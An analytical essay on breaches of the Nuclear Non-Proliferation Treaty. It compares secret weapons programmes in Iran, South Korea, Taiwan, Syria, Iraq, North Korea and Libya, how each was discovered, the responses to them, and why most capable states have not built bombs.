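In January 2020 Iran's foreign minister, Javad Zarif, had already said that Iran would consider leaving the treaty if the Europeans took its case to the Security Council. They did so in 2025, but Iran stayed. After the referral in September 2026, members of parliament submitted a withdrawal bill to the Presiding Board, which manages parliament's business, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). When a reporter asked Baghaei whether the ministry meant to use the bill as diplomatic leverage, he said the debate was very serious.

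The pressure has since spread beyond parliament. On 12 November the Assembly of Experts said that examining withdrawal, revising the defence doctrine and building the necessary deterrence had become unavoidable. It left the decision to the supreme leader, according to the statement reported in Tehran Times' *Assembly of Experts calls revision of Iran's defense doctrine an inevitable necessity*. Parliament's leaders also say they are waiting for the state to decide.

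The government is divided over nuclear weapons as well as the treaty. A growing number of clerics and officials want to drop the commitment not to build them, according to a New York Times report cited by The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet. Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, confirmed that the leadership was discussing whether to keep its doctrine if there was another war, but said it had decided nothing new. President Masoud Pezeshkian and Rouhani still support a peaceful programme. Ali Khamenei had declared nuclear weapons forbidden by Islam, and his son has not publicly settled whether that ruling stands.

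By early December, Trump had said that the United States no longer wanted an agreement, and Baghaei had insisted that Iran would not discuss its nuclear programme until the war and the blockade ended, according to India TV's *Trump rules out deal with Iran*. On 4 December, Pezeshkian said that Iran was ready for dialogue. The same day, Trump said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume strikes once it had a new government, according to The American Conservative's *Iran War Day 280*.

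### Breach, hedging or defection

Iran has defected in the limited sense that it is in serious breach of its safeguards agreement. The evidence for the breach was once limited to old uranium traces, but since June 2025 Iran has also declined to account for enough uranium for about ten bombs.

Iran has not withdrawn from the treaty, and there is no public proof that it has tried to build a weapon since 2003. American officials have consistently said that it had not decided to build one. Until June 2025 its conduct is best described as hedging. Under inspection, it accumulated far more uranium enriched to 60% than any civilian use required, and stopped a short technical step from weapons grade. The stock gave Iran bargaining power and a quick route to a bomb, but it also gave Iran's enemies a reason to attack before it could build one.

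Nobody outside Iran can say with confidence what it has been doing since. If the uranium is still buried and no centrifuges are running, Iran has lost most of its ability to build a bomb quickly. If it has moved even 42 kilograms of the 60% stock to a small hidden plant, it has enough material for one significant quantity. A few hundred advanced centrifuges could enrich that further in weeks, and the IAEA does not know how many Iran has. Iran would have no need to give notice under Article X to do this, since IAEA inspectors are already shut out and treaty membership still brings it Russian and Chinese diplomatic support.

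## South Korea and Taiwan: weapons programmes stopped under American pressure

Studying the four defectors alone cannot show what held other members back. South Korea and Taiwan each faced a hostile neighbour that claimed its territory, had capable scientists, and worked secretly towards a bomb while belonging to the NPT. Both relied on the United States for their defence and most of their nuclear industry. American officials found out and made South Korea stop in 1976 and Taiwan in 1977 and again in 1988.

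### Project 890

Park Chung-hee, the general who had ruled South Korea since 1961, began to doubt American protection around 1970. North Korean commandos had tried to reach his residence in 1968. President Nixon withdrew a division of about 20,000 troops, a third of the American force in South Korea, and then opened relations with China without consulting Park.

*Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* (Hayes and Moon, 2011) reconstructs the South Korean programme mainly from a CIA report of June 1978. A lone physicist had been working on a weapon design since 1972, and in December 1974 Park authorised a proper programme, code-named Project 890, with separate teams for missiles, nuclear warheads and chemical warheads. The missile team grew to more than 250 people. About fifty worked on the nuclear warhead, and the CIA thought squabbling and incompetence had kept them from getting far.

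The scientists also had no plutonium. South Korea's two research reactors were American and unsuited to making it, and the country's first nuclear power station was still under construction. Park's officials therefore sought a small plutonium-fuel plant from Belgium, a reprocessing plant from France, and a research reactor from Canada of the type India had used to make plutonium for its 1974 test. American officials calculated that the French plant could separate 20 kilograms of plutonium a year, or two and a half significant quantities, if it ran continuously.

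### How Washington found out

The purchases revealed the programme. Burr (2017) publishes the American cables in *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I*. In July 1974 the embassy in Seoul reported only a "visceral feeling" that senior defence planners wanted a bomb. By November, American intelligence had learned that Park had told Korean journalists he had ordered a bomb to be built by 1977, and that his government was negotiating for the French plant. A French diplomat then confirmed the negotiations. IAEA inspectors played no part, because negotiating to buy a plant broke no safeguards rule.

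American officials disagreed about how close Park was. The November report to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger estimated that South Korea could have weapons by 1980 if it violated safeguards. In January 1975 the CIA's *South Korean Capabilities for Nuclear Weapons Development* (1975), which several agencies wrote together, estimated that a device would take at least ten years. The estimates differ partly because the second study considered a slower route, in which South Korea would copy a Canadian power reactor and run the copy outside safeguards. It estimated that the copy would not be ready until 1987.

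Park could have afforded a small weapons programme. The study estimated that making one or two weapons a year would cost about $200 million over a decade, when South Korea was spending about $1 billion a year on defence. South Korea was limited more by its technical skills. It would have had to learn to make heavy water, separate plutonium and shape explosives, while finding uranium that no supplier was monitoring.

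### Ratification without restraint

South Korea had signed the NPT in 1968 but not ratified it, and a Foreign Ministry official told the Americans that the intelligence service and the defence ministry opposed ratification. Canada, embarrassed by India's test, made ratification a condition of selling South Korea a power reactor, and Park ratified in April 1975. South Korea joined because a reactor supplier insisted, as did Libya that year and North Korea ten years later.

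Park Chung-hee had authorised the weapons programme four months before he ratified the treaty, and it ran for another twenty months afterwards. On a strict reading of Article II, South Korea was breaking the treaty throughout those twenty months. No government publicly accused it of doing so.

Ratification did not rule out the French plant either, since a member could lawfully own one under safeguards. Korean officials pointed out that Japan, which had not yet ratified the treaty, was buying a much larger one from France. When a Korean official offered to open the plant to American inspectors, Myron Kratzer of the State Department replied that the quality of the safeguards was not the issue. Washington did not want a plutonium plant in South Korea at all. The American ambassador, Richard Sneider, said Japan was treated differently because it "was not on the DMZ", the fortified border with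 North Korea. Washington was asking an ally for more than the treaty required, and the Koreans had reason to call this discrimination.

### The threat and the reassurance

In the late summer of 1975 Sneider asked South Korea to cancel the French contract. He offered American support for a shared reprocessing plant if other countries in the region agreed that one made commercial sense. He also warned that Congress would refuse an Export-Import Bank loan for Kori II, the country's second power reactor, if the French deal went ahead. South Korea refused to cancel in September and again in October.

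Kissinger had hesitated before approving this approach, and some of his officials thought he feared pressing a nervous ally too hard. Two of his staff, Jan Lodal and David Elliott, had warned that stopping the plant would not address South Korea's reasons for wanting a bomb. In December Kissinger decided to press harder anyway.

The other suppliers made this easier. France did not mind losing the sale as long as somebody compensated the French contractor, Saint-Gobain. Canada's reactor contract had to be signed by 26 January 1976, and the Canadians were now voicing much greater concern about the reprocessing plant. On 14 January the deputy prime minister, Nam, told Sneider that his government had come a "long way" towards cancelling and begged him not to rush it, according to a cable the State Department (1976) passed to its Ottawa embassy. Sneider answered that Washington would hold no further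 talks until South Korea cancelled. Park ended the negotiations with France that month, and the Canadian reactor sale went ahead. Kissinger later agreed with Canada's foreign minister that the allies had delivered a "knockout blow", according to the History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*.

Park did not suspend Project 890 itself until December 1976, after American officials had told his ministers directly that it endangered the alliance. Hayes and Moon think he was willing to do so mainly because the United States had shown that it would defend him. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger had reassured him in person in August 1975. A year later, when North Korean soldiers killed two Americans at the border, Washington sent warships and flew B-52 bombers on practice runs that North Korean radar could detect. The CIA also pointed to the weapons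 team's poor performance and Park's lack of an immediate need for a bomb.

It is hard to judge whether the threat or the reassurance mattered more, because both came from Washington in the same months and Park's own records may not exist. The next two years provide a rough test. In January 1977 the new president, Jimmy Carter, ordered plans for withdrawing American nuclear weapons and ground troops from South Korea. By September Park's missile engineers were back at work, and the country had bought lasers that might have been suitable for enriching uranium. In June 1978 the CIA still found no evidence of weapon design, reprocessing or a stock of bomb material. It concluded that some planners wanted to preserve the skills in case American protection failed.

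Carter abandoned the withdrawal in 1979, and Park's own intelligence chief assassinated him that October. General Chun Doo-hwan, who seized power next, scrapped what was left of the nuclear and missile work to win the Reagan administration's support. South Korea's interest in a bomb had grown when its confidence in the United States fell and faded when that confidence returned, although after 1976 these changes affected missiles and research far more than any weapon.

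### The experiments disclosed in 2004

The Additional Protocol, which took effect in South Korea on 19 February 2004, led to the disclosure of further undeclared work by the country's scientists. On 23 August, as it submitted its first declaration, the government told the IAEA that scientists had secretly enriched uranium with lasers in 2000 (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea*, 2004). Inspectors had already found traces of plutonium in samples from a research reactor in Seoul. When they asked about these, South Korea said that scientists had irradiated 2.5 kilograms of depleted uranium there in the early 1980s and studied how to separate the plutonium.

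The lasers produced only about 0.2 grams of uranium, enriched to 10% on average and up to 77% in places. The plutonium came to about 0.7 grams, less than a ten-thousandth of a significant quantity. South Korea said that the scientists had acted without the government's knowledge. That is possible, but the undeclared work included a series of experiments over many years.

IAEA inspectors found no evidence of a weapons programme, according to the Los Angeles Times (2004). On 26 November the Board's chair said the Board viewed the failure to report as a serious concern, but that the quantities were not significant, the experiments had apparently stopped, and South Korea had cooperated and corrected its accounts. The Board adopted no resolution and made no finding of non-compliance.

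Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) argues that South Korea had done everything the inspectors found Iran to have done up to 2003, and had enriched uranium to a level that only an interest in weapons could explain. The second claim is too strong, because a laser experiment can highly enrich a tiny amount of uranium without anyone planning a bomb. The first claim leaves out Iran's large plant at Natanz and Iran's changing explanations. The IAEA Board had also not yet found Iran in non-compliance in November 2004.

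The complaint still has some force. Eight months earlier, the Board had recorded Libya's corrected breach without imposing a penalty. Doing the same for South Korea would have caused Seoul some embarrassment, but it would have made the later case against Iran look more even-handed.

### Taiwan's reactor and hot laboratory

Taiwan's government, which had lost the Chinese civil war in 1949, started its programme after Communist China tested a bomb in 1964. Wu Ta-you, a physicist who advised President Chiang Kai-shek, argued against it but could not stop it altogether. The military-controlled Institute for Nuclear Energy Research did the work. Taiwan ratified the NPT in 1970. It lost its place in the IAEA soon afterwards, when most governments recognised Beijing, but the Agency kept inspecting it under an arrangement that included the United States.

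Taiwan got further than South Korea because it had a suitable reactor. Canada had sold it a 40-megawatt heavy-water research reactor, which started up in 1973 and, running steadily, could make very roughly 13 kilograms of plutonium a year. The Taipei Times (1999), summarising research by David Albright and Corey Gay, reports that Taiwan bought about 100 tonnes of South African uranium between 1972 and 1974 and was building a small reprocessing unit called the Hot Laboratory. An official of Taiwan's Atomic Energy Council said the laboratory could separate only about 15 grams of plutonium a year. At that rate, separating a significant quantity would have taken more than five centuries. But staff could learn there how to run a bigger plant, and in 1974 the CIA concluded that Taiwan was keeping a weapons option in mind.

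IAEA inspectors found signs of the plutonium work in 1976, and American diplomats raised the matter with the premier, Chiang Ching-kuo. That September he promised that Taiwan would not build reprocessing facilities, according to The Diplomat's *Declassified* (2016). His cabinet also said publicly that it did not intend to develop nuclear weapons. Taiwan depended on the United States for arms and for nuclear power fuel and equipment, so American officials did not have to spell out every consequence of continuing the work.

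The Carter administration was not satisfied with the promise and had the work shut down. In April 1977 Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, reported that Taiwan had closed its heavy-water reactor project and the Hot Laboratory (Taipei Times (2007)). In a cable the following year, the State Department demanded assurances that Taiwan would do no work on enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water production at any facility, at home or abroad. It also complained that, after 15 months, Taiwan had still not converted a laboratory designed to make plutonium metal. Such a laboratory is of little use in an ordinary power programme.

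### The restart and the defector

Taiwan later restarted the reactor, and in the 1980s its scientists secretly resumed work on separating plutonium. By then Washington had broken off formal relations with Taiwan and ended their defence treaty, though it still sold Taiwan weapons. The timing fits the pattern in South Korea, where doubts about American protection revived interest in a bomb, but there is much less evidence to test this explanation for Taiwan. The National Security Archive describes declassified American records on the 1980s as scarce or nonexistent, so this account relies largely on Albright and Gay's research and the memories of people involved.

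Chang Hsien-yi, a colonel and the institute's deputy director, had been informing the CIA for years. In January 1988 he left with his family for the United States, where he described the programme. President Chiang Ching-kuo died within days. American officials demanded that his successor, Lee Teng-hui, close the reactor, and Lee agreed. Taiwan shut it down that year, dismantled the unfinished separation plant and returned the heavy water to the United States. Chang has since said that he feared the bomb would provoke a war with China, but some people in Taiwan still call him a traitor.

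By later accounts, Taiwan was within a year or two of being able to build a bomb. It had scientists, uranium, and used reactor fuel containing many kilograms of plutonium, but it mainly lacked a plant to extract the plutonium. IAEA inspectors were counting the fuel and would probably have noticed a large diversion, but they did not expose the new separation plant. Washington needed a well-placed informant to find out about it, as inspectors in Iraq later needed Hussein Kamel.

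### Would South Korea go nuclear now?

South Korea could build a bomb much sooner today than it could under Park. Its power stations have produced used fuel containing tonnes of plutonium, though the country has no plant to separate the plutonium from the fuel. A South Korean newspaper estimated in 2016 that building a bomb would take about a year and a half. North Korea had no bomb in Park's time and now has dozens.

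In August 2026 Gallup Korea found that 65% of South Koreans favoured the country having its own nuclear weapons and 30% opposed it, according to The Korea Times' *65% of S. Koreans support nuclear armament* (2026). Support was 78% among backers of the conservative opposition and 60% among those of the governing Democratic Party. The question did not mention possible sanctions or damage to relations with Washington.

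The East Asia Institute, a research organisation in Seoul, has asked a similar question each year, about support for nuclear armament "if the North Korean nuclear threat persists". The results, reported in the Korea JoongAng Daily's *South Korean support for nuclear armament nears 70% amid North Korean threat* (2026), help to show whether American reassurance affects that support.

| Year | Support | What had changed |
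|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 69.6% | North Korea carried out a series of missile tests |
| 2023 | 58.5% | The United States strengthened its nuclear guarantee |
| 2024 | 71.4% | North Korea and Russia drew closer |
| 2025 | 67.5% | |
| 2026 | 69.1% | |

Support for a South Korean bomb fell 11 points in 2023, after the Washington Declaration, in which the United States promised to consult South Korea on nuclear planning and South Korea reaffirmed its commitment to the NPT. The fall is too large to be sampling error, so reassurance probably did reduce support. But support recovered a year later, while the declaration was still in force. Fear of North Korea does not fully explain the demand. In the Gallup poll, 55% saw no risk that the North would start a war, and 58% of them still wanted a bomb. A guarantee against invasion is unlikely to satisfy people who want nuclear weapons for status or independence.

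Sputnik's *民调：逾60%韩国人支持韩国拥有核武器* (2026) reports that the South Korean government has nevertheless repeatedly ruled out nuclear weapons because of the threat of sanctions, and that President Lee Jae-myung still seeks a Korean peninsula free of them. South Korea also imports its reactor fuel, and Hayes and Moon expect that suppliers such as Australia, Canada and the United States would cut it off if South Korea pursued nuclear weapons.

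Seoul has instead sought more nuclear technology with American consent. In November 2025 the two governments announced that Washington approved of South Korea building nuclear-powered submarines and would support a process leading to civilian enrichment and reprocessing. In May 2026 South Korea published a plan for at least three submarines running on low-enriched uranium, with the first due to launch in the mid-2030s. It will need an arrangement with the IAEA before it takes the submarine fuel out of safeguards. Fifty years ago Washington blocked a reprocessing plant because it would have given Park access to plutonium. If South Korea now gets enrichment and reprocessing plants, it will be technically closer to a bomb, and its restraint will depend more on political choice.

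The alliance could fail to restrain South Korea in two ways. First, South Koreans could lose faith in American protection, as Park did. Their reaction could spread to Japan, since a survey reported in Dang's *Japan, South Korea not for nuclear weapons* (2026) found that support for nuclear weapons in either country could rise quickly if the other acquired them first. Second, Washington could stop objecting. In a survey reported in The Korea Daily's *US poll on South Korea* (2026), 71% of American voters opposed a South Korean bomb. But Donald Trump took a relaxed view of a South Korean or Japanese bomb during his 2016 campaign, and South Korea would have much less to fear from sanctions if the United States did not want to impose them.

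## What the breaches have in common and where they differ

South Korea and Taiwan worked towards a bomb while they were members of the treaty, and the IAEA's Board never found either of them in non-compliance. Syria was under such a finding for fifteen years, although nobody has proved that it wanted a bomb of its own. Like Iraq, it secretly built a plant that could have made bomb material, so it belongs in the comparison.

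### Syria's hidden reactor

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in Deir al-Zor province in eastern Syria. Israel did not admit to the raid until 2018, but in 2008 American officials said the building had held a nearly finished reactor. They said that North Korea had helped build it and that construction had begun in 2001. The government of Bashar al-Assad denied this and levelled the site.

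IAEA inspectors visited the Syrian site once, in June 2008, and their samples contained particles of chemically processed natural uranium. In October 2011 Syria offered to let them back under certain conditions but would not discuss other places they wanted to see, according to *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), which Olli Heinonen, a former head of the Agency's inspectors, wrote for the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR).

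According to *The IAEA and Syria* (Hibbs, 2011), Washington urged Amano, then the Director General, to demand a special inspection. He instead checked American photographs against public information and concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor. Hibbs says that the Agency's experts were virtually certain and that its lawyers added the qualification. On 9 June 2011 the Agency's Board found Syria in non-compliance by 17 votes to 6 and referred it to the Security Council.

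Russia and China voted against the finding, so Hibbs correctly expected the Council to do nothing. He attributes Russia's vote partly to anger over NATO's campaign in Libya. The case for action was also weak because even some supporters of the finding doubted that a destroyed reactor threatened world peace.

In 2024, shortly before rebels overthrew Assad, inspectors took samples at three places linked to the reactor. At one they found traces consistent with converting uranium ore concentrate into oxide (Arms Control Today, 2025). The new government promised unrestricted access. In a letter of 17 July 2026, it told the IAEA about a hidden store of nuclear material (Davenport, 2026, *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*).

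The Syrian store held about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 tonnes of it already made into fuel rods (Murphy (2026), in *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*). North Korea's small reactor at Yongbyon takes about 50 tonnes, so the Syrians had domestically made roughly one full load for a reactor of that size. Another site was connected with "planned reprocessing activities", according to the IAEA's confidential report, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

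Grossi called the reactor "almost completed" and very efficient at producing bomb material, but added that the old government's intentions "cannot be judged" (Murphy (2026), in *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says*). Kelley, the former inspector in Iraq, sees no evidence of a Syrian weapons programme. He suggested that the plutonium may have been meant for North Korea, possibly for resale, according to Arab News' *Syria no longer under UN nuclear watchdog probe*. The plans for reprocessing are good evidence that Syria wanted plutonium, but not of who would have used it. Syria broke its safeguards agreement whoever the plutonium was for.

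On 9 September 2026, the day it referred Iran to the Security Council, the Board terminated its finding against Syria without a dissenting vote. Delegates applauded, according to *U.N. nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe into Syria's past* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). Nobody has yet publicly established where the uranium came from. Britain's statement to the Board, *Syria* (Farrey, 2026), asked for further reports on this and urged Syria to accept the Additional Protocol.

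### Seven programmes compared

Several starting dates are uncertain. The table uses the first year with reasonable evidence of secret work on bomb material or design. The lag runs from that year until inspectors, another government or the public learned of the work. Western agencies knew something about Libya and Iran before the discovery dates given, so those two lags are upper limits.

| State | Joined | Secret work began | Discovery | Lag | IAEA Board finding | Outside response | Outcome |
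|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1969 | 1982 | 1991: American intelligence, a defector and inspectors | 9 years | Non-compliance, 1991 | War, sanctions, enforced disarmament | Programme ended in 1991 |
| North Korea | 1985 | About 1989 | 1992: inspectors' samples | 3 years | Non-compliance, 1993 and 2003 | Talks and a freeze; sanctions from 2006 | Left in 2003; tested a bomb in 2006 |
| Libya | 1975 | About 1982 | 2003: intelligence on Khan's network, then confession | 21 years | Non-compliance, 2004, reported for information only | Sanctions, secret talks, a seized cargo | Gave up the programme |
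| Iran | 1970 | 1985 | 2002: an exile group | 17 years | Non-compliance, 2005 and 2025 | Sanctions, the 2015 deal, two wars | Still a member; uranium unaccounted for |
| Syria | 1969 | 2001 | 2007: Israeli and American intelligence | 6 years | Non-compliance, 2011; ended in 2026 | Air strike; no Security Council action | Reactor destroyed; fuel disclosed in 2026 |
| South Korea | 1975 | 1972 | 1974: American intelligence | 2 years | None on the weapons programme | American threats and reassurance | Stopped in 1976 |
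| Taiwan | 1970 | After 1964 | 1974: CIA; 1976: inspectors | Up to 10 years | None | American pressure | Stopped in 1977 and again in 1988 |

The median lag is nine years, but it depends on how one dates the programmes. If Saddam Hussein ordered a bomb in December 1979, as Reiter believes, Iraq's lag is twelve years. In the 1970s and 1980s, North Korea also broke an older agreement covering particular facilities, and inspectors learned of this only in 1993, according to UNIDIR's study.

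The route to the bomb seems to affect how long a program stays hidden. Iraq, Iran and Libya relied mainly on enrichment and stayed hidden for 9, 17 and 21 years. South Korea, Taiwan, North Korea and Syria wanted plutonium from a reactor and were discovered within ten years. A reactor is hard to disguise, and a state that wants to buy one has to ask a foreign government, while centrifuges can fit into an ordinary industrial building. The comparison is rough, because Washington had unusually good access to its allies in Seoul and Taipei, but North Korea and Syria had no such ties and their detection lags were also short.

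Early discovery did not guarantee a good outcome. Inspectors caught North Korea within about three years, but it still built the bomb, while Libya went undetected for two decades and had only a few working centrifuges to give up. Other governments' options depended largely on how much bomb material the state already had, or could quickly make, when they found out.

### Who makes the discovery

North Korea's was the only one of the seven programmes that inspectors were the first to expose. Even there they had to use their judgement, because the first gap they found between the declared and actual material was 60 grams, below the 100 grams the Agency treated as a discrepancy (Findlay, 2015, *Proliferation Alert!*). Heinonen, one of the inspectors, argued that the North Koreans' evasive behaviour made the case worth reporting anyway, and after much debate the staff told the Director General.

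In Taiwan the inspectors found signs of plutonium work two years after the CIA became suspicious. In Iraq they did much of the work to uncover the programme, but they needed American images and a defector to know where to look. Spies, informants or exiles led the detection in the other four countries. Heinonen writes that detecting a clandestine plant usually takes intelligence capabilities that the IAEA lacks.

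Inspectors are better at detecting breaches at places they are allowed to enter. They noticed traces of plutonium in Seoul and, in 2004, inconsistencies in Egypt's reports. In North Korea, too, they took their samples at a plant the country had declared.

None of the eight states whose breaches Heinonen reviews had an Additional Protocol in force at the time of the breach. This may be because cheating is harder under the protocol, or because states with something to hide avoid it. South Korea's case supports the first explanation, since the government admitted its laser experiments while preparing its first declaration under the protocol. Iran's case supports the second, because it never ratified the protocol and twice stopped applying it when relations worsened.

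All seven programmes began in secret, but the governments responded differently once they were discovered. South Korea and Taiwan stopped under private pressure, though Taiwan later started again. Libya confessed, while Iraq and Syria denied everything and cleared away the evidence. Iran and North Korea continued in the open, and their programmes lasted longest after discovery. Secrecy had let the two countries build plants and train engineers, but after exposure their programmes depended on the governments' ability to withstand punishment.

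### Alliances, oil and old wars

South Korea and Taiwan depended on a protector that opposed their plans and could enforce its wishes. The Soviet Union used similar influence to make Libya and North Korea join the treaty. Hibbs writes that the two superpowers enforced compliance among their client states for over three decades.

An alliance can also shield a state from punishment, as China and Russia have shielded North Korea, Syria and Iran. An ally may be more tempted to build a bomb when it doubts its protector, as the South Korean and Taiwanese cases suggest. North Korea was separating plutonium as the Soviet Union collapsed, though the timing alone does not prove a connection. The other four states had no protector comparable to the one South Korea had in the United States. That may have made a bomb more attractive, but many countries without a protector have never tried to build one.

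Oil income is a less consistent common factor. Iraq, Iran and Libya depended on oil exports, but Syria exported much less and the other three practically none. The CIA's cost estimate for South Korea suggests that a small programme did not need large oil revenues. Oil exports also gave other governments something to sanction, as they did with Iran in 2012.

Nearly all the cases involved governments that had already fought a war. The two Koreas had fought each other, Taiwan's government had lost a civil war to the Chinese Communists, Syria had fought Israel, and Iran began its centrifuge work in the fifth year of its war with Iraq. Libya is the exception, because Gaddafi sought a bomb in 1970, before his border wars with Egypt and Chad. But a history of war does not distinguish the defectors from other members. Egypt fought several wars with Israel, and inspectors found that it had failed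 to report small amounts of nuclear material but saw no sign of a weapons programme.

### What followed each response

Air strikes on reactors in Iraq and Syria had very different results. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam expanded his programme and hid it. After Israel bombed Syria's reactor, no evidence has emerged that Assad tried again. Syria had one reactor and relied on North Korean help, and a civil war began there in 2011. Iraq had a team of trained physicists, plenty of money and several ways to enrich uranium. A strike is probably more effective against a state that cannot rebuild without foreign help.

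After the strike on Syria, it was still unclear what else the government had. It kept 73 tonnes of natural uranium outside safeguards for nineteen years, and the IAEA learned of it only when a new government chose to disclose it. The delay did little harm, because natural uranium can't be used to make a bomb without a reactor or an enrichment plant. The uranium enriched to 60% that is missing in Iran is far more dangerous.

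South Korea and Taiwan both rolled back their nuclear weapons work after pressure from the United States, their protector, without war or a UN resolution. Taiwan restarted its work once Washington was less closely involved, and the United States had to press it again. The United States could not have used the same method on Libya or Iran, since neither relied on it for defence.

Agreements that left the equipment in place delayed nuclear programmes without ending them. The 1994 Agreed Framework stopped North Korea's plutonium production for eight years, and the 2015 deal held Iran to its main limits for about three and a half. Both states quickly resumed the restricted work once the agreements broke down. In Libya, the United States and Britain removed the centrifuges within months, so Gaddafi had little left to restart when he later complained about his reward. The difference is partly due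 to expertise, because Libya had never learned to run its equipment, while Iran and North Korea had skills that could not be removed.

Sanctions helped persuade Libya and Iran to negotiate, but neither made concessions because of sanctions alone. North Korea's case does not show whether early sanctions would have worked, because the UN Security Council imposed none until after its first nuclear test.

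No state abandoned a programme simply because the IAEA Board had found it in non-compliance. The Security Council had ordered Iraq to disarm before the Board voted, Libya had already surrendered its equipment, and Syria ignored the finding until its government fell. These findings are mainly useful as a step towards penalties.

The Board has often been divided too. Findlay shows that the number of votes in favour fell steadily across the findings against Iraq in 1991, North Korea in 1993, Iran in 2005 and Syria in 2011. According to Hibbs, this was partly because many developing countries no longer trusted the Agency's technical judgement. Support has since recovered a little, from 17 votes for the finding against Syria to 19 for the second finding against Iran, in 2025.

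### How many breaches?

The number of breaches depends on how a breach is defined. One member has left the treaty and built a bomb. The Board has adopted resolutions finding five states in non-compliance (Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria). Carlson counts six, because the Board also reported Romania to the Security Council.

Romania reported its own breach. In May 1992 the government that had replaced the Communist regime told the IAEA that scientists had secretly conducted laboratory reprocessing experiments in December 1985, and it asked for a special inspection. Like Syria's new government, it had no reason to protect its predecessor's secrets. The Director General reported the breach to the Board orally. The Board adopted no resolution, but its chair recorded "non-compliance by the former regime", and the Board then had the matter reported to the Security Council for information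 only.

UNIDIR's study counts eight breaches by adding South Korea and Egypt. Egypt had failed to declare imported uranium and thorium, irradiated small amounts of both and dissolved them in a laboratory, and not given the Agency the design of a pilot plant. The Director General called the repeated failures "a matter of concern". The Board made no formal finding, and the Agency considered the questions settled in 2008. Goldschmidt thinks both states were in effect non-compliant. He argues that a failure to declare material cannot count as a small reporting mistake, and that it must count as non-compliance if it lasts a long time or the state hides it.

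A list of members that tried to get a bomb would leave out Egypt and Romania and add Taiwan, which none of these counts includes. Syria's place on it would be doubtful. South Korea is among the eight because of laboratory experiments disclosed in 2004, but it would be on this list because of Park's weapons programme, which never came before the Board. Adding Taiwan to the eight gives nine known cases among some 190 members, or just under 5%.

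### What the comparison cannot settle

Seven cases are too few to separate the effects of alliances, money, war and technical skill, particularly as the cases are connected. The network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea, and North Korea then helped Syria. Without Khan, there might have been fewer breaches, or the programmes might at least have taken longer. North Korea is also the only treaty member that went on to build a bomb, so any explanation of its success rests on one example.

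Undiscovered programmes are a more serious problem. At the start of 1990, Iraq, North Korea, Libya and Iran were all doing secret nuclear work that the IAEA had not discovered. An analyst counting known breaches then would have concluded that the treaty was working almost perfectly. The present count may also be too low. The nine-year median includes only programmes that came to light, and any that remain hidden would tend to lengthen it. A programme that began in 2020 could easily still be secret. Better satellites, environmental sampling and the Additional Protocol have probably shortened the time to discovery, but there are too few recent cases to measure by how much.

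Membership is also a poor measure of a government's intentions when it joined. Libya, South Korea and Taiwan had all begun looking for a bomb before they ratified the treaty. They joined without giving up that goal, either because a supplier or protector wanted them to or because refusing would have attracted suspicion.

Even reluctant membership had some value, because North Korea's eventually allowed inspectors to take the samples that exposed its first declaration as false.

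## Why most states able to build the bomb have not

Apart from the nine known violators of the NPT, its roughly 180 members have, as far as anyone knows, complied with it. Most of these states could not have built a bomb if they had tried. A few dozen could have, among them Canada, Germany, Japan and Sweden, and political scientists have argued for more than twenty years about why they did not. Several of their explanations depend on American power, or on cooperation between Washington and Moscow, and may not apply for much longer.

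### Forecasts and counts

On 21 March 1963 a reporter asked John F. Kennedy whether he still had any hope of a treaty banning nuclear tests (*The President's News Conference*, 1963). Kennedy said that without one, ten countries might have nuclear weapons by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Real Time 1960s, *Following are some highlights from President Kennedy’s news conference this evening*). Four countries had them at the time. By 1975 seven did, counting Israel's undeclared weapons and India's single test.

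Kennedy was describing what might happen without a test ban, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a partial one that August. The ban may be part of the reason his figures proved too high. But it still allowed underground tests, and France and China refused to sign it, so it is unlikely to have kept eight or more states from the bomb by itself.

Later forecasts were also too high. After India's test in 1974, the CIA estimated that ten other countries had the means and the motive to follow, according to Bunk, an American history website. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have acquired nuclear weapons since.

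Between 2003 and 2006, Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, gave three different estimates of how many states could build nuclear weapons. In 2003 he told Le Monde that 35 or 40 countries "could produce a weapon in just a few months" if they broke the treaty, according to CBS News' *Dozens Have Nuke Potential*. The next year he said that 40 or more countries had the know-how, according to The Seattle Times' *U.N. official says 40 nations capable of making nukes* (2004). In October 2006 he warned that 20 or 30 states, besides the nine that had nuclear weapons, could build them "in a short time", according to The Daily Star's *30 new countries could acquire nuclear arms* (2006).

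His numbers vary because knowing how to build a bomb, owning used reactor fuel and running a plant that makes bomb material are different things. Fox News' *U.N. Agency* listed Canada, Germany, Sweden, Belgium, Switzerland, Taiwan, Spain, Hungary, the Czech Republic, Slovakia and Lithuania as countries that had at least one of these. Fewer than ten non-nuclear-weapon states run an enrichment or reprocessing plant of any size. For the others, "a few months" was far too short, since by one estimate even South Korea, with one of the world's largest nuclear industries, would need about a year and a half. Most of the 35 to 40 could build a bomb within a few years if nobody stopped them.

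*When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) gives the best count of states that considered or pursued nuclear weapons, with dates and evidence for each case that other researchers can use in statistics. It finds that 31 states at least explored a weapons programme, 17 launched one and ten acquired weapons they could deliver. Fourteen therefore stopped at exploration, and seven launched a programme but never acquired deliverable weapons. Several cases are matters of judgement, and another summary of the paper gives 16 launches instead of 17.

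Ten states have built nuclear weapons. South Africa gave its weapons up, which leaves nine today. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine never had programmes of their own, but they inherited Soviet weapons in 1991 and handed them over to Russia within five years in return for money and security assurances.

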